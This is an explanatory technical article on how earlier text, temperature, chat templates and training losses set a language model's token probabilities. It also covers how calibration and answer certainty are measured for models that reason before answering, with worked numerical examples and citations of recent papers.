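# How earlier text sets a language model's token probabilities, and what that means for measuring the certainty of its answers

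## How a language model assigns a probability to the next token in a conversation

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word (spaces, digits and punctuation marks count as well), and every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and described an English-German translation model with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, but they still produce a reply by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next.

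The probability a language model gives each token, including the tokens that state an answer, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. The context is all the tokens the model has as input when it predicts the next one, including any developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier words. The same model can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia in one conversation and 0.55 in another. Readers may naturally take the higher number as a sign of greater certainty, but what it shows about certainty depends on how the context enters the calculation.

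### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each prediction the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting known as the temperature, which is 1 by default,

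$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and only three tokens can come next, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Real vocabularies are far larger. Raising *e* to each logit gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107. Dividing each of the three numbers by that total gives the probabilities in the first column of figures below.

| Next token | Logits 2, 1, 0 | After a user remark: logits 2, 2.5, 0 | Logits 2, 1, 0 at temperature 0.5 |
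|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.359 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0.592 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.016 |

Suppose the user now adds, before the model replies, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and this remark raises the logit of "Sydney" by 1.5. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and equals *e* to the power of that difference. The remark therefore multiplies the odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra" by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. The odds rise from 0.37 to 1.65, which makes "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra". "Melbourne" loses nearly half its probability, although its logit does not change, because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

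The probabilities in the last column differ because of temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before softmax, which doubles the gaps between them and raises "Canberra" to 0.867, although the model has computed the same logits as before. A developer or user sets the temperature when the model generates text, and it sharpens or flattens the distribution without changing which token is most probable. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and generation becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most of the benchmark runs in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight coding model, use temperature 0. A token probability is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, because 0.867 might reflect a helpful context or only a low temperature. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained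 on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### From one token to a whole reply

Softmax gives the probability of one token. For a longer text the chain rule of probability applies: the probability of the whole is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ (the part of the context that stands before the model begins its current reply),

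$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The rule holds exactly for any probability distribution over sequences, so it adds no assumption about how language works. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models that solve mathematics problems in Bangla, uses the same product as its training target, separately for replies that contain only an answer and replies that give worked reasoning before the answer.

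A reply of three tokens with conditional probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as replies get longer. A hundred tokens at 0.95 each have a probability of about 0.006, even though each token was likely, so the raw probability of a long reply depends more on its length than on its quality. Researchers who want one number for a whole reply often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which they calculate by averaging the logarithms and converting back. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use this length-normalised figure as one measure of confidence. It gives 0.95 for the hundred-token reply and about 0.88 for the three-token one. Because it averages over every token, a reply with twenty near-certain filler words and one uncertain name will still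 score well.

### How a chat becomes one sequence of tokens

A language model receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens, although on the screen it looks like an exchange between two parties. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, written for developers who use the company's software library, explains that every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained on chats.

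The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are system (directions on how the model should behave, usually at the start), user, and assistant (the model itself). A chat template, which comes with the model, joins the messages into a single string and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Many templates also add the marker that opens an assistant message to the end of the string, so that the model's next prediction belongs to its own reply. A tokeniser then turns the string into a list of token numbers.

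These markers are tokens, so they shift the logits as other tokens do. Hugging Face warns that without the opening marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Models learn different marker conventions in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model (a model trained only to predict text), but Mistral-7B-Instruct's format wraps the user's messages in a pair of instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before every message. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

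A more elaborate format is "harmony", which OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models. It has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool, the last for the output of programs that the model calls. Each message consists of a start marker, a header with the role, a marker that opens the content, the content and an end marker. OpenAI gives an example reply to the question "What is 2 + 2?" as 36 token numbers. Eighteen of these tokens form a short reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, ten are markers and labels, and eight form the visible sentence "2 + 2 = 4." The digit 4 is the 34th token, so the model assigns it a probability with the question, the trace and "2 + 2 =" already in its context. That probability may differ from the share of all possible replies that would end in 4.

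Software also removes text from the context. OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning trace from an earlier reply once that reply has ended in a final answer. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the model's input includes "2 + 2 = 4." but not the reasoning that led to it. If the model called a tool during its reasoning, the trace stays in because the model needs it to continue. So the context can differ from the conversation on the screen. It may contain developer instructions that the user never reads, and it may lack text that the model produced earlier.

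### How earlier tokens reach the next prediction

Inside the model, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another is attention. Vaswani and colleagues first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in their base model), and add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in their case. In each layer, every position produces three further vectors by learned multiplications: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position, which gives a score for how strongly the two match. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length and puts them through softmax. The results are weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with the queries, keys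 and values stacked in $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and with $d_k$ for the length of a key,

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

This is the same softmax as before, so three earlier tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 would again get weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Here the weights determine how much each token's value contributes to the current position. Every layer runs several such calculations in parallel (eight in the original transformer), then applies a small network to each position separately. After the last layer, another learned multiplication converts the vector at the final position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

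A mask makes attention causal, which means that each prediction can depend only on the tokens before it. Before the softmax, the layer sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, later tokens get no weight. The original Transformer applied the mask in its decoder, which wrote the translation, but not in its encoder, which processed the source sentence. Chat models generally keep only the decoder and process the prompt and reply as a single masked sequence.

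The attention mask lets each position attend to all earlier tokens but no later ones. Any earlier token can therefore affect the next prediction in a single attention step, however far back it is. Vaswani and colleagues counted these short paths among the advantages of their design over older networks, which had to pass information along position by position. An earlier token also acts indirectly, through the vectors of the tokens that follow it. Some newer models limit how far back certain layers can attend. Mellum 2 has three sliding-window layers, in which a position attends only to a stretch of recent tokens, for every ordinary layer, and the ordinary layers keep distant text within reach. A given remark may still have little effect on an answer, since a trained model may give it almost no weight.

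Under causal attention, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when later tokens arrive. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache and, for each new token, computes only that token's query, key and value. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the same keys and values for all the earlier text at every step. The cache holds intermediate results of the calculation rather than a summary or a separate memory, and the new token's query is still compared with the stored key of every earlier token that the layer's attention covers. If someone edits a word in the middle of a conversation, the software has to recompute everything from that word onwards. The stored keys and values also depend on the model's weights, so Mellum 2's developers recompute the cache after every weight update during reinforcement learning.

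The same model given the same context can assign slightly different probabilities to a token, and the differences sometimes exceed rounding error. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes two copies of the same model, one set up for training and one for generating text, that disagreed on the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Low-precision arithmetic accounts for some of the disagreement. More of it comes from the architecture, because Mellum 2 routes each token to a few of its 64 "expert" subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Its developers exclude a token from training when the ratio between the two probabilities falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. A published token probability therefore carries some measurement error even when the model and context are fixed, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 is too small to support much of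 a conclusion.

### Tokens the model samples and tokens someone supplies

When the model writes, software draws each token at random according to the probabilities from softmax. With the probabilities in the first column of the table, it would pick "Sydney" in about one reply out of four. Software then adds the token to the context, and the model predicts the next token from the updated text. The same calculation also gives a probability for each word the user typed, but the user chose those words without using the model's probabilities.

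Once tokens are in the context, the model processes those a person typed and those it generated in the same way. It turns both into vectors and computes keys and values from them, and later positions attend to both. The sequence records which token was chosen but not how probable it was, so a "Melbourne" sampled at a probability of 0.090 is recorded in the same way as a "Canberra" sampled at 0.665. The vectors at the preceding position, where the model made the prediction, may retain some information about how improbable the token was. But those vectors would be the same if a person had typed the same tokens in the same places, because the calculation is, apart from rounding, a fixed function of the token sequence and contains no separate record of where each token came from.

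Role markers are a clue to who wrote the text, and a model can learn in training to respond to "Sydney" differently after a user marker than after an assistant marker. However, a marker doesn't guarantee who wrote the text that follows it. Developers can prefill a reply by writing its opening words inside the assistant's message and letting the model continue, so the assistant marker can precede words that the model did not generate. Hugging Face recommends prefilling to steer the format, for instance by starting the reply with the opening of a JSON record, and its software also lets developers prefill the reasoning trace. Researchers can use the same technique to give a model an answer that it did not produce.

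Measuring a model's certainty requires knowing which tokens the model sampled and which were supplied to it, because only sampled tokens are evidence about its distribution. If a model writes "Sydney" in 25 of 100 fresh replies, its probability of writing a reply with "Sydney" is probably near 0.25. If a user writes "Sydney" a hundred times, that is no evidence of what the model would have written otherwise, though it may well change what the model writes next.

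### Which tokens the training counts

A model learns its probabilities by way of a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For each token in the training text the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, a text that continues with "Canberra" costs 0.41 and one that continues with "Sydney" costs 1.41. In the first and longest stage of training, every token in the text counts. The later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, usually under the name of instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, often counts only the tokens of the model's replies. With $m_t = 1$ for tokens $w_t$ inside a reply and $m_t = 0$ for everything else,

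$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) already trained on multi-turn chats in this way, and the practice is still common in 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) counts a prediction only if its target token belongs to an assistant response. The version of Mellum 2 that answers directly learned from all assistant turns in a conversation, while the version that reasons first learned only from the last turn, including its reasoning trace. This is a convention, and training software does not always apply it automatically. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* computes the loss only on the completion by default for prompt-completion pairs, but for chat data the developer has to turn on the restriction to assistant messages.

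The usual practice of training only on reply tokens, with a weight of 0 on the prompt and 1 on the reply, may not be the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets, varying the weights on prompt and reply tokens. The usual weights did not give the best average score over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairings of base model and dataset. The best weights beat them by an average of about 6.55% in relative terms, with gains ranging from 0.45% to over 20%. Some of that gain is expected, because the study compared the best of 35 settings with a single fixed one. A small weight on the prompt seems worth trying, though the exact benefit is uncertain.

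The user's words still affect training when they are left out of the loss. *EKLAV* (2026) points out about a related method that masking a token removes its direct loss, but later tokens still attend to it, so it still influences their predictions and the updates to the model. Reply-only training therefore teaches a model to predict replies given what users write, but does not directly train it to predict what users write. The probabilities an assistant assigns to the user's words deserve less trust than those it assigns to its replies, because the last rounds of training never corrected them.

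### Calibration and expected calibration error

None of this settles whether a probability of 0.9 deserves to be taken at face value. The usual standard is calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Among all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

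for every value of $c$. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and cannot be checked on a single one, because a single answer is simply right or wrong. It also depends on which questions are in the set. A model may be calibrated on trivia and badly off on arithmetic.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into $K$ groups by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its number of answers $n_k$:

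$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\,\bigr|$$

If a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and six are right, its accuracy is 0.6 and it is overconfident by a gap of 0.3. The ECE is also 0.3 because there is only one group. If the model gives ten more answers, each with a confidence of 0.5, and five are right, the new group has no gap. The ECE over all twenty answers falls to 0.15, although the first ten are as overconfident as before.

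A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative or inaccurate. If it assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Errors can also cancel within a group. Suppose a group contains ten answers at 0.81, all of them right, and ten at 0.99, eight of them right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the group shows no gap. Small samples can also produce gaps by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 0.9 would get exactly nine right only about 39% of the time. Comparisons of ECE are most informative when they use many questions and the same groups throughout.

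The definition also doesn't specify how to obtain the confidence. In a multiple-choice test where the whole reply is one letter, the obvious choice is the probability of that letter, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that base models are typically well calibrated at the level of single tokens. An open question is harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token sequences with different probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many replies, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. Zhang and colleagues' length-normalised probability needs only one reply and scores its exact wording. The two measures can give quite different ECEs for the same model on the same questions.

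## What the chain rule implies about the certainty of a final answer

A calibration test compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, the obvious measure of confidence is the probability of the tokens that state the answer. The chain rule shows that this probability can be near 1 even when the model would often give a different answer if run again. This follows from the derivation alone for any model that samples one token after another, but finding the size of the effect in a particular model requires measurement.

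### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

With $x$ for the prompt as before, write $r$ for the reasoning trace and $a$ for the final answer. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, a method for choosing among several sampled replies, start from the chain rule's split of a reply into two factors:

$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The second factor, $p(a \mid x, r)$, is the answer-token probability, which is the probability of the answer given the prompt and the trace that the model wrote. Software can obtain it from a single reply.

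The answer distribution, $p(a \mid x)$, is how often the model would reach each answer over all the traces it could write. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, define a model's confidence in its answer this way:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Researchers have to approximate this sum because it has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{400}$ possible traces of 100 tokens.

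Both formulas give the probability of what the model would write, not the probability that the answer is correct. Correctness depends on a set of valid answers that exists independently of the model. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicit in its definitions. If a model would name Sydney as Australia's capital in 95 of 100 replies, 0.95 accurately describes its behaviour, but the answer is still wrong. Relating either probability to accuracy requires comparing the model's answers with known correct ones.

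### An example with two traces

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model can write only two traces.

| | Probability of the trace | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first trace | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After the second trace | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Before any trace | | 0.602 | 0.398 |

The last row comes from the sum over traces, which for A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.594 + 0.008 = 0.602. If the model writes the first trace, the probability of A at its final tokens is 0.99, but a user who asked the same question many times would get B about two times in five.

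The figure of 0.99 is the correct probability of A once the first trace is in the context. Li and colleagues write that conditioning on the trace inflates the probability of the answer. In this example, the inflation comes from letting the trace determine which answer is measured. An answer picked in advance shows no inflation on average, because the probability of A after the trace still averages 0.602 over the two traces. But people usually look up the probability of whichever answer the trace has reached, which is 0.99 after the first trace and 0.98 after the second, an average of 0.986.

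You can't tell how large the gap is from a single reply. Suppose the second trace also led to A, with probability 0.98. Then $p(A \mid x)$ would be 0.986, but someone who saw only the first trace would still see 0.99. The probability of the trace does limit the possible values of $p(A \mid x)$. If the first trace has probability 0.6, then $p(A \mid x)$ is between 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.994. For a real trace of several hundred tokens, $p(r \mid x)$ is usually so small that the limits are practically 0 and 1.

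Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The entropy of the answer is 0.97 bits before the trace, 0.08 bits after the first trace and 0.14 bits after the second. The weighted average after a trace is about 0.11 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty disappears while the model writes, although it looks nothing up and receives no new facts. A random draw selected between the two traces, and the entropy of that draw was 0.97 bits.

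The trace can still be useful, because it may contain a calculation that the model could not do without writing it down. But $p(a \mid x)$ already includes this benefit, since each term in the sum is the probability of a whole reply, including its reasoning.

Lower entropy does not necessarily bring the model closer to the truth. If B is the right answer, the first trace cuts the entropy from 0.97 to 0.08 bits but also cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.398 to 0.01. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that steps which reduce answer entropy need not, on average, favour the valid answer. They argue that any link between lower entropy and correctness comes from training, and their measurements fit that view. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probability of the right answer fell as entropy fell in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but rose as entropy fell in the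 instruction-tuned version.

### The answer distribution while the trace is being written

The answer-token probability and the answer distribution are the two ends of one sequence. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the answer distribution after each prefix, that is, after the first $k$ tokens of a trace:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_k)\; p(a \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_k, s)$$

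Here $s$ runs over every way the model could complete the trace. The expression equals $p(a \mid x)$ at $k = 0$ and $p(a \mid x, r)$ once the trace is complete.

Every completion begins with some next token $v$. Sorting the completions by that token and applying the chain rule gives

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_k)\; p_{k+1}(a \mid v)$$

where $p_{k+1}(a \mid v)$ is the answer distribution if the next token turns out to be $v$. The present value is therefore the average of the possible next values, each weighted by the probability of the token that leads to it. If an answer stands at 0.5 and two next tokens are equally likely, one of them can take it to 0.9 only if the other takes it to 0.1.

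Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) illustrates it with a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the present holdings. The property doesn't depend on writing from left to right. *Just on Time* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in varying order, to limit the chance that a later step overturns a leading candidate. An answer with a probability of 0.02 has at most a 4% chance of reaching 0.5 at any later point in the reply, because a higher chance would push its expected probability above 0.02. A high value of $p_k$ in the middle of a trace therefore means that the reply is likely to end with that answer.

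*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies a different martingale property, for a model that answers a question repeatedly with its previous answers in the context. This property requires that the model's predictions not drift systematically from one answer to the next. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this, because the second and third answers are different events and the chain rule guarantees the averaging only for one fixed event, such as the final answer of the present reply.

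The expected entropy of the answer cannot rise as the model writes. Entropy is a concave function, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its parts have on average, and $p_k$ is a mixture of the possible values of $p_{k+1}$. A single token can still raise the entropy. Suppose answer A has probability 0.9 and answer B has probability 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. In one reply out of ten, the next token is "Wait", which lowers A's probability to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1 bit. In the other nine, A's probability must rise to about 0.944, where the entropy is 0.31 bits. The average entropy over all ten replies is 0.38 bits, which is below the original 0.47.

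Some growth in certainty along a trace is bound to occur, so it is weak evidence of good reasoning. If a program picks a digit at random, writes it down and then copies it as its answer, the entropy of its answer falls from 3.3 bits to zero. The answer token always has probability 1, even though the program had a 0.1 chance of giving that digit before it picked.

### User messages and changes of sampler

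The averaging property requires that the model draw the next token from the same distribution that supplies the weights in the sum. A user's message breaks this condition because the user chooses the words. Suppose the probability of A is 0.602, and it falls to 0.3 in the next reply after the user writes "I think it's B". The chain rule doesn't require that another message raise it above 0.602. If every user wrote the same sentence, the average probability of A after the message would be 0.3.

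The average would be preserved if the model sampled the user's message from its own probabilities. Real users don't follow those probabilities, and training only on replies gives the model little reason to predict user messages well. A message can therefore shift the distribution in any direction, and it can raise the entropy in every conversation where it appears. The same is true of a search result, a developer's instruction or a prefilled opening. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the message may contain a fact the model lacked. Once the model starts its next reply, the averaging property applies again from the new distribution.

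The sampling settings matter too. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate their trajectories at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which here keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the probability. They use the same settings for the trace and for the continuations that estimate $p_k$. If the settings differed, that alone could make the average drift. Changing the settings also changes the answer distribution. If one token decides between the two traces in the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first trace's probability from 0.6 to 0.69, and $p(A \mid x)$ rises to about 0.69 with it. Greedy decoding always takes the first trace and always answers A.

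Even with matched settings, the measured values won't average out exactly, because the study estimates each one from 16 continuations. For a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.12.

### Adding up the wordings of an answer

The chain rule gives probabilities for strings of tokens, so the probability of an answer $a$ is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Suppose a model gives three wordings of the right answer probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and gives the only wording of a wrong answer a probability of 0.30. The wrong answer is the most probable string, although the right answer has a total probability of 0.70.

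*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests that score each option by its string probability. When asked what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, a model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which leaves less for the listed option, "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but a lower one when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

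One way to avoid penalising an answer option for rare wording is to divide its probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. The corrected score is a ratio that can exceed 1, so it may help to rank options but doesn't measure how certain the model is.

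Losing probability to other wordings doesn't always change which answer ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss as the probability of all synonyms of the listed options minus the probability of the options as written. It also points out that the loss cannot change the model's choice if the strings outside the list hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. With options at 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the remaining 0.10 is too little to close the gap of 0.15, but the probability of the top answer could still be 0.50 instead of 0.40 if all of the remainder belongs to its synonyms.

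Entropy over strings also overstates uncertainty about the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates connecting words such as "wait" from the substance of a trace, using the classical identity that total entropy equals the entropy over groups plus the average entropy within them. The same identity can separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its wording. In the example with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, the entropy over strings is 1.985 bits, of which 0.881 come from the choice of answer and 1.104 from the choice of wording.

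In practice, a parser does the grouping. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* puts numbers into a standard form, maps letters to options and assigns unreadable output to a separate null category. A parser that treated "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers would report disagreement where there is none. Reading only the first token of the answer causes the opposite error of treating different answers as the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) point out in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that the labels "very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very".

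### How length distorts the score

A long string's low probability, as in the earlier hundred-token example, is correct for the string but doesn't measure certainty about the answer. It is low partly because a longer text has more equally good alternatives, and the probability is divided among them. Summing over traces avoids this problem. If the first trace's probability in the example were divided among a million paraphrases that each led to A with probability 0.99, each paraphrase would have a tiny probability, but $p(A \mid x)$ would still be 0.602.

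Averaging over tokens doesn't fully solve this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to sort questions by topic. When they scored labels by the product of their token probabilities, short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" came up too often. When they used the geometric mean instead, "Business & Finance" came up too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &". Suppose the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.99, and "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.30. The product is higher for "Sports" (0.30 against 0.094), but the geometric mean is higher for "Business & Finance" (0.455 against 0.30), even though the model had only a 0.10 probability of starting that label.

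Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same two opposite biases in longer texts. On translation, summarisation and school mathematics, uncertainty based on the whole sequence's probability rose with length, while two measures that average over tokens fell. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so both trends are distortions in that task.

Mathematics is different, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and length helps somewhat to predict errors. *TokUR* (2025) reports that dividing by length made log-likelihood worse at detecting wrong reasoning on three mathematics datasets, and that length alone did fairly well. Leang and colleagues compared the total log-probability of each trace with the answer-token probability on competition mathematics. When the total was high and the answer-token probability was low, 62.2% of the answers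 from Llama 3.1 8B were right, compared with 39.0% in the reverse case. Part of the total's advantage may come from length, because the total favours short traces. However, a length-normalised version of their ranking method did about as well, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

### Forced answers and continued sampling

Researchers often want to know where a model stands partway through a trace. The cheap method is to stop it and make it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adds the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) interrupts after every sentence, adds "Therefore, the final answer is", and collects 100 answers at each point. With $e$ for the inserted text, the forced-answer distribution is

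$$f_k(a) = p(a \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_k, e)$$

The probability of a forced answer differs from $p_k(a)$, for which the model first finishes its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a forced answer as bypassing the remaining steps.

Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 reaches 408 in 99 of 100 replies when it can write out the steps, so $p_0(408)$ is 0.99. Forced to answer at once, it might give 408 a probability of only 0.1. As it writes out the steps, this forced value climbs towards 0.99 in nearly every reply. $p_k$ could not rise like this in nearly every reply, because its average has to stay where it started. The averaging property doesn't apply to the forced value, because the researcher supplied the words in $e$. The forced value rises because the model is doing the calculation, so the rise doesn't show that the outcome was in doubt.

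The size of the difference depends on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small Qwen 2.5 models after the first step of school mathematics problems. They already had the right answer on fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which used forecasting questions, an immediate forced answer matched the most common freely reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those from the first quarter of 2026. Forcing the answer took 50 to 70 times less compute. A forced answer may be a reasonable substitute for a reasoned one where reasoning mostly refines an initial guess, but it is a poor one where the answer has to be calculated.

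Using forced answers can also lead researchers to attribute a change in the answer to the wrong sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, forced answers changed most at sentences that carried out a calculation, but an earlier sentence may already have determined that the calculation would follow. Continued sampling would show the change at that earlier sentence, because the model would go on to do the calculation.

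Near its end, a trace may already state its result. When Papamichalis and Ruane fed shortened traces back to models, between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from answers restated in the text. A forced answer at that point may be little more than a copy, in which case a probability of 0.99 mostly measures how reliably the model repeats what it has just written.

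## A theory of when a model's probabilities match its accuracy, and its tests

Researchers noticed that language models' probabilities often match their accuracy before anyone had a good explanation for it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. They also provided some of the early evidence that base models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole reply is one letter. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, and found that its expected calibration error rose. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that OpenAI recorded the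 rise but did not examine how the distribution of scores had changed.

Both results concern the probability of a single token. In a November 2025 paper, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple ask when a model is calibrated over the meanings of whole replies, and propose why this calibration would arise.

### Calibration over meanings

The definition uses a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a reply and returns an answer class, so that different wordings of the same answer are grouped together. The probabilities of these classes form the answer distribution $p(a \mid x)$. The confidence is the agreement rate, the share of sampled replies that fall into the largest class. A model is calibrated over meanings if, among all questions with an agreement rate of 0.7, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other rate.

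The definition allows any collapsing function, even one that sorts replies by their first letter, and a model may be calibrated for one function but not for another. The definition also covers only the most common answer, so even if a model meets it perfectly, a second most common answer with a share of 0.2 need not be right 20% of the time.

### The argument from training loss

Suppose a model has an agreement rate of 0.7 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. One could improve it by multiplying the probability of every reply in the top class by $e^{\tau}$, with $\tau$ a little below zero, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1. Write $c$ for the confidence and $a$ for the accuracy. The average loss on those questions then changes by

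$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - \tau a$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$, here 0.1, so decreasing $\tau$ slightly lowers the loss. The best value of $\tau$ brings the confidence to exactly 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If confidence and accuracy were equal, the slope would be zero, and because the curve is convex, no other value of $\tau$ would lower the loss. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every collapsing function, where $\tau$ can differ between confidence levels. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

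The theory then assumes that a base model has already made any improvement that is easy to learn, because its training consists of lowering this loss. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them. The assumption is more plausible for language models than for image classifiers, some of which are badly overconfident, because developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. Classifiers are often trained past that point because their developers care about accuracy.

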